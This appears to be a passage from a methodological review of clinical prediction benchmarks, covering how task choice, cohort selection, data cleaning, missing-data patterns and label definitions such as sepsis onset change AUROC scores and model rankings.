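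Eligibility criteria can affect the result even when the question stays the same. Sapir and colleagues used R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains, to measure how much a glucose sensor improved predictions of fasting glucose. The sensor raised R² by 0.195 in a group of 2,380 participants, but by 0.145 among the 1,816 who also had the three other measurements the researchers wanted to compare. Each figure comes from predictions scored on fewer than 400 participants, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

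One physician reviewed all the PhenoBench task descriptions, without specialists for each of the 15 areas. The main comparison of models includes only 52 of the 90 tasks. The data also come from volunteers rather than hospital patients, so a model's rank on PhenoBench is weak evidence of how well it would perform on a hospital ward.

### Do narrow tasks give the wrong ranking?

The argument so far rests on plausibility. A narrow or clinically pointless task might still rank models correctly, and then these broader task sets would matter less for comparing methods. Pollet and McDermott tested this in September 2026 by rebuilding 12 model variants in one framework and training them on two databases, MIMIC-IV (364,627 patients) and NWICU (25,923 patients from Northwestern hospitals). About 18% of the MIMIC-IV patients had an intensive care stay, compared with about 90% in NWICU.

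For each database they used two sets of ten tasks. Experts wrote the clinical tasks, which include kidney injury within 48 hours, readmission within 30 days and death within 90 days of discharge. Where appropriate, the rules exclude patients who already have the condition. For the random tasks, software picked a code from the database and a period of time, and the model had to predict whether the code would appear in the patient's record within that period. One task asks whether staff will place a certain size of intravenous catheter within a year, and another whether a patient will get a diet order within three days. (Death came up once in each random set.)

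Pollet and McDermott compared twelve models, which form 66 pairs. In each setting, meaning one database and one type of task, they averaged each model's AUROC over the ten tasks and noted which model in each pair was ahead. When they compared two settings, the same model led in both for 76% to 92% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. The figure was 91% for random and clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV, and 92% for the two random sets, although they came from different hospitals and had different tasks.

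Earlier research on images gave some evidence of this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an experiment in which six well-known algorithms made similar gains on a new image collection and on the original one.

However, the high agreement comes mostly from the top and bottom of the ranking. One model came first in all four settings, and the same three always came last. Agreement was lowest, at 76%, between random and clinical tasks within NWICU, which is the comparison that matters to someone hoping to skip the clinical work. Excluding the top model and the bottom three leaves eight models, and in the published averages 15 of their 28 pairs changed order between the random and clinical tasks. RETAIN, a neural network from 2016, fell from third to ninth. Many of the gaps were small, so chance probably explains some of the changes. Random tasks seem reliable for identifying very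 strong and very weak methods, but not for ordering the ones in between.

### Why an average can't choose a model for one use

Even when averages agree, the order of the models can differ from task to task. Pollet and McDermott also counted reversals, cases in which one task puts a pair of models in the opposite order from the average for that setting. They then split the variation in AUROC into three parts: how well each model does across all tasks, how easy each task is for all models, and the interaction, which reflects models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks.

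| Setting | Reversed pairs | Due to model | Due to task | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, random | 8.3% | 78.2% | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| MIMIC-IV, clinical | 15.2% | 51.0% | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| NWICU, random | 10.9% | 62.3% | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| NWICU, clinical | 16.7% | 66.0% | 9.6% | 24.4% |

The interaction is more than twice as large for clinical tasks. Some of the changes behind these percentages are large, as the AUROCs of five models on four of the MIMIC-IV clinical tasks show. MEDS-Tab-large and ICU-XGBoost are gradient-boosted trees, MEDS-Tab-LR is logistic regression, and the other two are neural networks.

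| Model | Circulatory failure, 8 hours | Kidney injury, 48 hours | Readmission, 30 days | Death after discharge, 90 days | Average of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.901 | 0.858 | 0.785 | 0.923 | 0.860 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.759 | 0.910 | 0.833 |
| ICU-XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.839 | 0.805 |
| MEDS-Tab-LR | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.689 |
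| BEHRT | 0.424 | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.907 | 0.605 |

BEHRT had the worst average of all 12 models and did no better than guessing on circulatory failure. Yet it came fifth on death after discharge, well ahead of ICU-XGBoost. It uses only slowly changing information such as diagnoses, which helps little in predicting the next eight hours but may be very informative about the next three months.

Some of the reversals are probably noise. Pollet and McDermott accepted clinical tasks with as few as 40 positive or negative cases but required 150 for random tasks, and the circulatory failure task has only 45 positive cases. Each model also has just one score per task, so the interaction includes chance error.

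One result suggested a real pattern. Six clinical tasks exist in both hospitals' databases, and the two model rankings for the same task had an average correlation of 0.60 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation). Pairing each of the six with a different one from the other hospital gave a correlation of 0.44 (permutation test, p = 0.019). Noise alone would not make rankings for the same task more alike than rankings for different tasks. But the correlation across all other pairs of tasks, including random ones, was 0.55, which was no longer clearly different from 0.60.

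The six tasks were low sodium, low platelets, a high white cell count, readmission, discharge within a week, and death after discharge. Kidney injury was not included, although both databases have a version of that task.

A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about whether a new method is generally promising from crude tasks, which can be defined without clinicians. But a hospital that wants warnings of kidney injury can't rely on the ranking of models from those tasks. On the NWICU kidney task, ICU-XGBoost came first with 0.859, ahead of MEDS-Tab-large with 0.844, even though it trails by 0.06 on average across the ten clinical tasks there. With 79 cases of kidney injury, that lead may be due to chance, and only a larger test on kidney injury could show whether it is.

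*TabBioMed* (2026) shows a similar pattern for models for tabular data. It compares the ranking of 13 models on biomedical datasets with their ranking on TabArena, a general-purpose benchmark. The same five models lead both rankings overall, but only three of the top five match within each type of prediction, such as yes-or-no outcomes.

### Can the horizon explain the exceptions?

Researchers could predict some of the reversals if they knew which features of a task favour which model. Pollet and McDermott tested whether the prediction horizon is one such feature, using the random tasks, which look ahead from one day to two years. They compared the neural networks MEDS-EIC-AR, which was pretrained to predict the next event in a record, and MOTOR, which was pretrained to estimate the time until various events next occur. MOTOR should therefore do better relative to MEDS-EIC-AR over long horizons.

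In NWICU, MOTOR's advantage grew with the prediction horizon, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (p = 0.016). In MIMIC-IV the correlation was 0.48, which could be chance (p = 0.16). A second hypothesis was that BEHRT would also do better over longer horizons. That correlation was strong in MIMIC-IV, at 0.81 (p = 0.015), but absent in NWICU, at −0.14 (p = 0.71). Each hypothesis was clearly supported in only one of the two databases, with ten tasks in each. The horizon is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would take many more tasks.

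### The success of boosted trees

MEDS-Tab-large, which came first in all four settings, applies an old learning method to a very large table. Its software summarises every code in the database over several periods of the patient's past, which produces 5,983,579 inputs for MIMIC-IV and 1,103,767 for NWICU. The model averaged an AUROC of 0.87 over all 40 tasks. ICU-XGBoost, which is based on the boosted trees in the 2017 audit by Johnson and colleagues, uses a small set of hand-picked inputs and averaged 0.80.

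The wide table was not enough by itself, because logistic regression on the same kind of table averaged only 0.71. The combination took about 28 hours per random task to prepare and train on MIMIC-IV, compared with two hours for MEDS-EIC-AR and 11 seconds for ICU-XGBoost, though the hardware was not standardised.

On PhenoBench, Sapir and colleagues compared ten methods in 160 matched tests, and XGBoost, the same boosted-tree software, had the worst average rank. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, beat XGBoost in 100 of the 160 tests, although the difference was unclear when each of the 52 tasks counted equally. Six pretrained models for tabular data ranked highest, but they beat ridge regression by an average of only 0.01 in R².

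The two findings are compatible. Most PhenoBench tasks involve predicting a continuous measurement in a few thousand volunteers, and its boosted trees were not given a table with millions of inputs. Pollet and McDermott did not test the pretrained tabular models that did best on PhenoBench. Anyone who cites either study for or against boosted trees should say which kind of task and which inputs they mean.

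### How far the 2026 results reach

Pollet and McDermott used only two databases, both from American hospitals and centred on hospital and intensive care, so their results may not carry over to general practice or outpatient clinics. They ranked the models by AUROC alone, and ranking them by calibration could give a different order. They also did not systematically repeat the training with different random seeds (the numbers that set a model's random starting point), so models with similar scores might change order in a second run.

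The models were also reconstructions, which AI coding agents built for all 12 variants, with one agent per model and the same template, tests and human review. This gave each model similar attention, but Pollet and McDermott did not consult the original developers and acknowledge that errors may remain. BEHRT's low scores, for example, could partly reflect a poor reconstruction. McDermott also helped create the two methods with the highest overall averages, MEDS-Tab and MEDS-EIC-AR, and the MEDS data format used throughout the study. Rebuilding may have degraded models designed for that format less than older models that had to be adapted to it.

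## Selecting patients and cleaning their data

Two teams can choose the same task, such as predicting death in hospital after 24 hours of intensive care, and still test their models on very different patients. Each team sets age limits and a minimum stay, and decides whether a patient may appear more than once. It also decides how much missing data to tolerate, which readings to delete and how to fill the gaps. Johnson and colleagues could not rebuild many published cohorts because the papers left out such details. These selection and cleaning choices can change the AUROC more than switching models does, mainly because they change the case mix.

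### How easy patients raise the AUROC

Suppose researchers test a model on 200 patients who died and 1,000 who survived, and its AUROC is 0.70. The survivors were all "hard negatives", meaning they were seriously ill and hard to tell apart from the patients who died. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 200,000 pairs, and the model ranks 140,000 of them correctly by giving the patient who died the higher risk.

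The researchers now add 1,000 patients who were recovering well from routine surgery. All of them have lower predicted risks than every patient who died. That adds 200,000 pairs, all in the right order:

AUROC = (140,000 + 200,000) / 400,000 = 0.85

The number of deaths cancels out, so the AUROC is an average of 0.70 and 1.00, weighted by the number of survivors of each kind. With 9,000 well patients instead of 1,000, it would be 0.97, but the model would be the same and no more useful. A ward that calls a doctor whenever a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold would get the same correct calls and false alarms as before, unless the threshold were low enough to include the well patients.

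Case mix also affects comparisons between models. A second model might have an AUROC of 0.74 against the hard negatives, 0.04 higher than the first model's. If it also ranks every well patient correctly, its lead on the mixed cohort is only 0.02. If it ranks only 90% of the pairs with well patients correctly, its AUROC on the mixed cohort is 0.82, lower than the first model's. The relevant comparison depends on whether the hospital wants to monitor everyone or to tell its sickest patients apart.

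Deaths that are easy to predict raise the AUROC, just as easy survivors do. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, used the first six hours of intensive care data to predict death in hospital within 30 days. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.897 on all 9,806 test patients. Without the 55 who died during those six hours, the AUROC was 0.892. The drop implies that the network ranked those 55 patients above about 99% of the survivors.

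Among the 7,729 patients who stayed at least 24 hours, the AUROC was only 0.872. Requiring a minimum stay removes the earliest deaths and the patients well enough to leave within a day, so it removes cases that are easy to predict from both the patients who died and those who survived. This figure may come from a version retrained without the earliest deaths, but retraining changed the AUROC by only 0.002 on the same patients. The minimum stay lowered the AUROC by about 0.025, roughly twice the network's lead over logistic regression with the same inputs.

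### Who gets into the cohort

Three other papers used version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV: *SurvBench* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2025), *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) and *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026). The largest of the four cohorts is more than three times the size of the smallest.

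| Paper | Minimum stay | Other main restrictions | Patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | None | First stay only | 65,366 | Death in hospital within 30 days |
| Mesinovic and Zhu | 24 hours | One stay per patient | 51,838 | Death in intensive care within 10 days |
| Pike | 48 hours | Stays from 2013 onwards | 21,682 | Death in hospital |
| *Causal-Transformer* | 48 hours | First stay only, no more than 40% of core vital signs missing, no earlier kidney failure or dialysis | 18,419 | Acute kidney injury |

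Some of these restrictions follow from the task, such as excluding patients already on dialysis when predicting new kidney injury. Others are made out of habit or convenience, and their effects are harder to see.

Upper age limits matter more than a lower limit of 18, which removes nobody from MIMIC-IV because its intensive care data covers only adults. eICU, a public database from American hospitals, records the age of its oldest patients as "greater than 89". SurvBench's software drops these patients because that entry isn't a number, but it keeps patients of the same age in MIMIC-IV. The model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.853 for patients aged 80 or above, compared with 0.897 overall, so outcomes are probably a little easier to predict in a cohort without the very old.

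Requiring patients to stay at least as long as the observation window ensures that each has a full set of data at the prediction time. An upper limit on length of stay is harder to defend. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) predicted death from the first 24 hours of data but included only stays of 24 to 72 hours. At 24 hours, doctors cannot know which patients will stay beyond 72, so a hospital could not identify the kind of patients on whom the model was tested.

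Ismukhamedova and colleagues kept only each patient's first intensive care stay, which reduced the cohort from 94,458 stays to 65,366. This avoids counting frequent patients several times, but it also removes every return to intensive care, which a model in clinical use would have to handle. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) instead drew one hospital admission per patient at random, which keeps some later admissions. Using all stays comes closest to a hospital's real workload, but no patient should appear in both the training and the test data.

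Rules about missing data can exclude more patients than any other rule, although they look like quality control. *Organ-Agents* (2025), which presents a simulator of human physiology built on language models, excluded 11,853 patients from its external test data for missing measurements during their stay, more than for the five other reasons combined. Death or discharge within 24 hours accounted for 1,096 exclusions.

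These rules can also affect patients with and without the outcome differently. In *Predicting atrial fibrillation and flutter using BEHRT* (2026), researchers planned to have four controls for every patient with the heart rhythm disorder, but then required at least three years of continuous disease history. Controls had patchier records, so only about 2.3 per case remained, and the share of cases rose from 20% to about 30%. The remaining controls had long medical histories and were probably sicker than average, which would make them harder to distinguish from cases.

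Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, varied such rules systematically. They predicted death in hospital among COVID-19 patients, using pooled records from more than 70 American institutions, and made four choices in two ways each:

- identify COVID-19 by a laboratory test or by diagnosis codes
- find hospital stays by a text search or by a ready-made marker
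- accept a positive test up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission
- require an exact time of admission or accept a date alone

The four rules gave 16 cohorts. The researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and gradient-boosted trees with fixed settings, and tested models from one cohort on the others. Requiring an exact admission time affected the AUROC most, although it sounds like the most trivial of the four. This is possibly because institutions record times differently, so the rule may in effect select hospitals. It also changes the inputs, because without an exact time the first 48 hours become two calendar days.

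### Selecting patients with hindsight

Palliative care often starts only in the last weeks of life, so hospitals want to know at admission which patients will probably die within a year. A team at NYU used this task to compare two ways of building a cohort from one hospital's admissions between 2013 and 2016. The backward method starts from each patient's date of death, or last contact for survivors, and works back to one suitable admission. The forward method takes admissions as they occur and checks whether the patient died within the following year.

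Suppose a woman enters hospital in January 2014 and March 2015, then dies in June 2015. The forward method counts her first admission as a negative case, because she lived for another 17 months, and her second as a positive one. The first is hard to tell apart from a positive case, since she probably already had some of the illnesses that killed her. The backward method keeps only one admission per patient, so she can't appear in both groups. It discarded about three quarters of the admissions and kept 23,579, while the forward method kept 92,148.

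The team trained a random forest on each cohort. When they repeatedly trained on part of a cohort and tested on the rest, the two methods looked equally good, with AUROCs of 0.899 (backward) and 0.904 (forward). They then tested both models on the same 17,868 admissions from 2017, which included readmissions and patients with little medical history. The backward model's AUROC fell to 0.832 and the forward model's only to 0.883, a gap that the first test had not shown.

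The forward model also had about four times as many admissions to learn from, and the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the extra data. The 2017 cohort wasn't entirely realistic either. The team had to leave out 39% of that year's admissions, mostly because they could not tell whether the patient had survived the year.

A prospective study avoids this kind of selection because researchers follow patients from admission without knowing what will happen. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) reports such a study, run at three NYU sites between October 2018 and June 2019. The model predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospice care within 60 days of admission.

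### Filters that change values and filters that drop patients

Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested eleven cleaning steps, or filters, one at a time on public intensive care data, mainly MIMIC-III. The inputs were seven vital signs for each of the first 24 hours, or 168 cells per admission. On each filtered version, they trained a random forest of 300 trees with the same set-up to predict death in hospital and, as a separate task, a stay of more than three days in intensive care.

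| Filter | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven range filters, one per vital sign | Delete impossible readings, such as a heart rate below 1 or above 600 | Single values |
| Gap filling | Fill an empty hour with a weighted average of the three nearest readings | Single values |
| Long missing segment | Drop the admission if any vital sign is missing for 10 hours in a row | Who is in the cohort |
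| Long gap | Drop the admission if all seven are missing for 2 hours in a row | Who is in the cohort |
| High invalid data | Drop the admission if at least 10% of cells are empty or zero | Who is in the cohort |

The heart rate filter shows how much a few bad values can matter. It removed 507 of 1,158,296 entries (0.04%), which lowered the highest heart rate from 9,999,999 to 459 and the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4, while the median stayed at 86. The upper limit is high on purpose, because the heart can reach 500 beats per minute in ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. SurvBench limits heart rates from its Swiss database to 250, so the same extreme reading could be left unchanged in one study and halved in another.

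The same cleaning step could help one task and harm the other. Several filters made predictions of death more accurate, but removing impossible values from all seven vital signs made predictions of long stays slightly less accurate. This drop does not justify keeping the impossible values. If such errors are more common among patients with long stays, for example, a model can use them to predict a long stay, which makes the unfiltered score too high.

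Subedar and colleagues report contradictory results for the filters that drop patients. They write that these filters harmed the prediction of death by removing patients with interrupted monitoring, which made the two outcome groups more alike. Elsewhere, citing the same chart, they write that the high-invalid-data filter made the groups more distinct and prediction easier. They also say they scored all versions on the same patients, which is possible only if the filters dropped patients from the training data alone. The study therefore gives good reason to report the use of these filters, but it can't show whether they raise or lower the score. It also tested only one type of model, so it can't show whether filtering changes how models rank.

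Their suggested check is still useful. Anyone with the data can compare the average vital signs of patients who died and patients who survived, before and after each filter. If a filter moves the two groups' averages in opposite directions, it has probably changed the difficulty of the task. They also recommend a significance test on the model's errors and treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the problem has changed. That cut-off is less convincing, because with tens of thousands of admissions, a trivial change can produce a tiny p-value.

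### Why missing tests carry information

A bedside monitor records the heart rate whether or not anyone is worried, but a doctor has to order a blood lactate test, and usually does so when they suspect something serious such as sepsis. A missing lactate result suggests that nobody thought the test necessary. The pattern of testing therefore partly reflects doctors' judgement, and a model can learn from it.

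Pike measured how much this adds to predictions of death in hospital. He trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC and tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. The inputs grew in steps:

| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
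| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places. Measurement patterns helped only in Boston, presumably because other hospitals have different testing habits. But when Pike trained on eICU instead, the patterns improved predictions both in Boston and in eICU hospitals left out of training. This held even with only 7,762 training patients, so the variety of hospitals may matter more than the number of patients.

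The choice of inputs also favoured some models over others. Three tree-based methods performed better with the trends when Pike tested them on eICU, while logistic regression with a penalty on large weights got worse as the inputs became richer. A team that uses a long list of inputs may therefore find a larger lead for trees than a team that uses a short one.

Filling in missing values can bias a comparison in a similar way. Suppose only half the patients had a lactate test, mostly the sicker half, and their average was 3.0, where a healthy value is below about 2. Filling the gaps with that average gives the untested patients, most of them fairly well, the lactate of a sick patient. Logistic regression has a single weight for lactate, so it raises the predicted risk of all of them. Boosted trees can partly correct for this because the filled-in values are all exactly 3.0, so splits just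 below and just above that value separate most of the untested patients from the rest. Some tree software also accepts missing values without filling.

Adding an input that records whether the test took place gives logistic regression the same information as the trees, and much of the trees' advantage may disappear. Ismukhamedova and colleagues filled missing values with the training average but also gave each model the number of times each item was measured, with zero for never. If a study fills gaps with averages and adds no such input, any lead it reports for trees may come partly from the filling.

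### Fixing the choices in advance

Mesinovic and Zhu built SurvBench so that different teams could make all these choices in the same way. The open software turns the raw files of four public databases into inputs for survival models, which predict whether and when an event will happen. A settings file records the choices, and a team can publish it with its results. By default, the software divides the first 24 hours of intensive care into six windows and averages the readings in each. It fills a gap with the patient's last value or, if there is none, the average in the training data, and it records separately which values were measured.

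*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) uses similar software, YAIB (Yet Another ICU Benchmark), which applies the same rules to build cohorts from several intensive care databases. YAIB's developers found that the dataset, cohort definition and data preparation often affected performance more than the type of model did.

Shared settings remove accidental differences, but the settings can still be wrong. Mesinovic and Zhu point out that averaging over four hours erases short swings in heart rate or blood pressure, which puts any model designed to use them at a disadvantage. SurvBench requires a stay of at least 24 hours, yet 57 patients in its MIMIC-IV training data have a recorded time of death less than 24 hours into their stay. The software takes the time of death and the end of the stay from different tables, which sometimes disagree. Every team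 that uses the default settings gets these patients, along with any wrong outcomes in the original records.

The same settings can also have different effects in different databases. SurvBench uses a version of HiRID, the Swiss database, in which the publishers had already filled the gaps. The software therefore finds no missing values there, compared with 62.8% in eICU, so a model can't learn from which tests were not ordered. SurvBench also doesn't provide a fixed split between training and test patients, so teams that want to compare their results must agree on one themselves.

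Models tested on the same cohort may still receive different information. Mesinovic and Zhu published reference results for several models, scored by concordance, a measure related to the AUROC that accounts for when deaths occur. Cox regression, the standard statistical method for survival data, and a neural network called DeepHit received only fixed details such as age and sex. On HiRID, they scored 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. The networks that process sequences also received 24 hours of vital signs and laboratory results, and they scored between 0.82 and 0.86.

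## Checking the labels

Two teams may test their models on the same patients with the same inputs and still get different results because they label the outcome differently. Some labels will also not match the patient's true condition, which is called label noise. Random errors lower every good model's AUROC without changing how the models rank. But if the errors follow a pattern that one model has learned, that model can rank above a better one.

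### Where labels come from

Death in hospital is one of the more reliable labels, since hospitals rarely fail to record it. For most other outcomes, researchers rely on data that staff recorded for another purpose.

Billing codes are the easiest labels to use, but staff assign them to get the hospital paid and may leave out conditions that don't affect the payment. *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction* compared billing claims with clinical signs of sepsis (blood cultures, antibiotics and failing organs) in 4.3 million encounters at 193 American hospitals. The claims had low sensitivity, meaning many patients with the clinical signs had no sepsis code.

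Researchers can instead label patients with a rule based on test results and treatments, such as "creatinine has doubled". The same rule applies to every patient, but it can only capture what somebody measured, and teams can implement it differently. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reviewed 34 studies, 32 of which used the same definition, Sepsis-3. The share of patients with sepsis still ranged from 0.15% to 50%. Much of that range must come from differences between the patients, but readers clearly can't learn much about who was labeled positive from the name of the definition alone.

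For X-rays, software usually extracts the labels from the radiologist's written report. Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LT 2024*, checked such labels against a manual reading of 406 reports. When the software recorded a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, it was right 95% of the time. When it recorded pneumonia, it was right only 19% of the time, perhaps because radiologists often mention pneumonia as a possibility. The language model GPT-4o did better, but only 44% of its pneumonia labels were right. Even perfect extraction reproduces only what the report contains. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses the gap between the labels a radiologist assigns from the report and those that radiologists assign from the image.

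Expert review is the most expensive source of labels, and experts can make the same errors as the model. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examined 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the label came from a reading of the same image the model was given, or its origin was unclear. If the disease doesn't show on the radiograph, the expert labels the tooth healthy, and a model that also misses the disease is scored as correct.

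### How random errors affect the AUROC

Let p be the share of labelled positives who really have the outcome, q the share of labelled negatives who really don't, and A the model's true AUROC. The observed AUROC comes from pairing labelled positives with labelled negatives, and each pair belongs to one of four cases:

| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Share of pairs | Share if p = 0.80, q = 0.95 | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
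|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | pq | 0.76 | A |
| Right | Wrong | p(1 − q) | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − p)q | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.01 | 1 − A |

In the second and third rows, both patients have the same true condition, so either is equally likely to score higher. This is where the derivation needs its main assumption, that errors are unrelated to the model's scores within each true class. In the last row, the two labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

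observed AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5)

With p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, the factor p + q − 1 is 0.75. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.80, and one with 0.86 appears to have 0.77. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. The factor is the same for every model tested on these labels, so their ranking doesn't change as long as p + q is greater than 1.

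The stronger model may not score higher when the two models are tested in different papers. If one team tests the weaker model on perfect labels and reports 0.86, while another tests the stronger model on noisy labels and reports 0.80, the stronger model will look much worse.

Labels with a q of 0.95 can also miss a large share of true cases when the outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a positive label, and 80 of those labels are right. Of the 900 negative labels, 5% are wrong, which is 45 patients. The labels therefore miss 45 of the 125 true cases, or 36%.

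The formula also implies that even a perfect model would score only 0.875 on these labels. On the text-mined pneumonia labels, where p is 0.19, it could score no more than 0.60, even if the software missed no cases. A model could score higher only if the labelling errors were not random and it used something the wrongly labelled patients had in common, such as hazy lungs that made the radiologist mention pneumonia.

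### When the errors depend on who gets tested

Many labels depend on a test, and researchers often label untested patients negative. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's cases are missed and wrongly labeled negative. A model trained on these labels may learn that the group is healthier than it is (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*).

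A small invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Eight patients may have a bloodstream infection, which only a blood culture can confirm. Doctors order cultures mainly for patients with a fever, but some infected patients have no fever. Model A relies on breathing rate and blood pressure, and model B relies mostly on temperature. Each model ranks the patients from 1 (highest risk) to 8.

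| Patient | Infected | Tested | Label | Rank, model A | Rank, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Positive | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Positive | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Negative | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Negative | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Negative | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | No | No | Negative | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | No | No | Negative | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | No | No | Negative | 8 | 8 |

Pairing the four infected patients with the four uninfected ones gives 16 pairs. Model A orders 15 of them correctly (AUROC 0.94) and model B orders 13 (0.81). But the labels mark only patients 1 and 2 as infected, so a researcher who has only the labels would pair those two with the other six. Model A then gets 7 of 12 pairs right (0.58), and model B gets all 12 (1.00). Model A loses points for ranking patients 3 and 4 highest, although both are infected.

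Here p is 1 and q is 4/6. If the errors had been random, the formula would give about 0.79 for model A and 0.71 for model B, which is the right order. The order reverses because model B gives higher scores to infected patients whom doctors tested than to those they didn't test.

One way to look for this problem in real data is to score only the predictions made before doctors acted on their suspicions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) did this for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and ran silently during 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model's AUROC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when counting only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test.

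The model may therefore depend partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. But excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3. The lactate restriction also raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis. This change in case mix probably explains part of the fall in AUROC.

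### When the label measures something else

A label can be recorded accurately and still measure something other than what the model is meant to predict. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, and fewer of them qualified for extra care.

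Checking the bills more carefully would not have solved this problem, because the costs were real. It would not necessarily help a comparison of models either. A model that uses past spending might predict next year's costs better than one that uses diagnoses and test results, but be worse at finding the sickest patients. To find out, researchers need to score both models on a more direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

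A noisy label and a stand-in often differ only in degree. A sepsis label based on antibiotics and blood cultures partly records what a doctor suspected. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found higher pooled scores for models tested on billing codes than for those tested on Sepsis-3. It treats the two as different prediction targets, because billing codes are closer to a diagnosis clinicians confirmed later, while Sepsis-3 is meant to capture an earlier stage. The higher scores are therefore not a reason to prefer the models tested on billing codes.

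### Three ways to date the start of sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and no single test confirms it. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are working. The definition doesn't specify when sepsis begins, but a model meant to give advance warning needs a start time.

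Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested three definitions of when sepsis begins that researchers use: the rise in SOFA, the first suspicion of infection, and whichever comes first. They counted an infection as suspected if doctors took a blood culture and gave antibiotics close together, and used the earlier of the two as the time of suspicion.

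A hypothetical patient enters intensive care at 7 a.m. Her SOFA score rises by two points at 9 a.m., a nurse takes a blood culture at 2 p.m., and antibiotics start at 5 p.m. Her sepsis begins at 9 a.m. under the first and third interpretations and at 2 p.m. under the second. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, so they would have included her only under the second. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the interpretation.

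For each interpretation, they trained and tuned gradient-boosted trees, an LSTM network and a Cox survival model on MIMIC-III data. The models updated each patient's risk every hour and had to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The table gives the AUROC from the main analysis, then the AUROC when all three interpretations used the third's exclusions, which were the strictest.

| Start of sepsis | Boosted trees | LSTM | Cox model |
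|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in SOFA | 0.832 / 0.832 | 0.805 / 0.796 | 0.799 / 0.785 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 / 0.851 | 0.856 / 0.805 | 0.844 / 0.795 |
| Whichever came first | 0.829 / 0.829 | 0.793 / 0.793 | 0.780 / 0.780 |

The models rank in the same order in every row. But changing the start time changed the AUROC of the LSTM and the Cox model by about 0.06, more than the largest difference between models within any row. If one paper had reported the trees under the third interpretation (0.829) and another the Cox model under the second (0.844), readers would have concluded that the Cox model was better than the trees, although it ranks last in every row.

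The strict exclusions remove most of this effect. The LSTM's range across the three rows falls from 0.063 to 0.012, and the trees' range from 0.040 to 0.022. The trees' lowest score is then higher than any score of the other two models, so the misleading comparison is no longer possible. Most of the label's apparent effect therefore came from which patients were in the cohort, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The patients whose sepsis began soon after admission were probably easy to identify.

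Other details of the definition mattered less. Changing the time window around the suspected infection in which a rise in SOFA counted had little effect on the AUROC, although it changed the size of the cohort. Accepting samples other than blood cultures as evidence of suspected infection lowered every model's score.

Larger differences between definitions can also change the measured rate of a condition. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied four established definitions to 286,759 encounters at a St. Louis hospital and found different rates of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the Epic model under three definitions: Sepsis-3, the one behind a Medicare quality measure (SEP-1), and one for public health surveillance (ASE).

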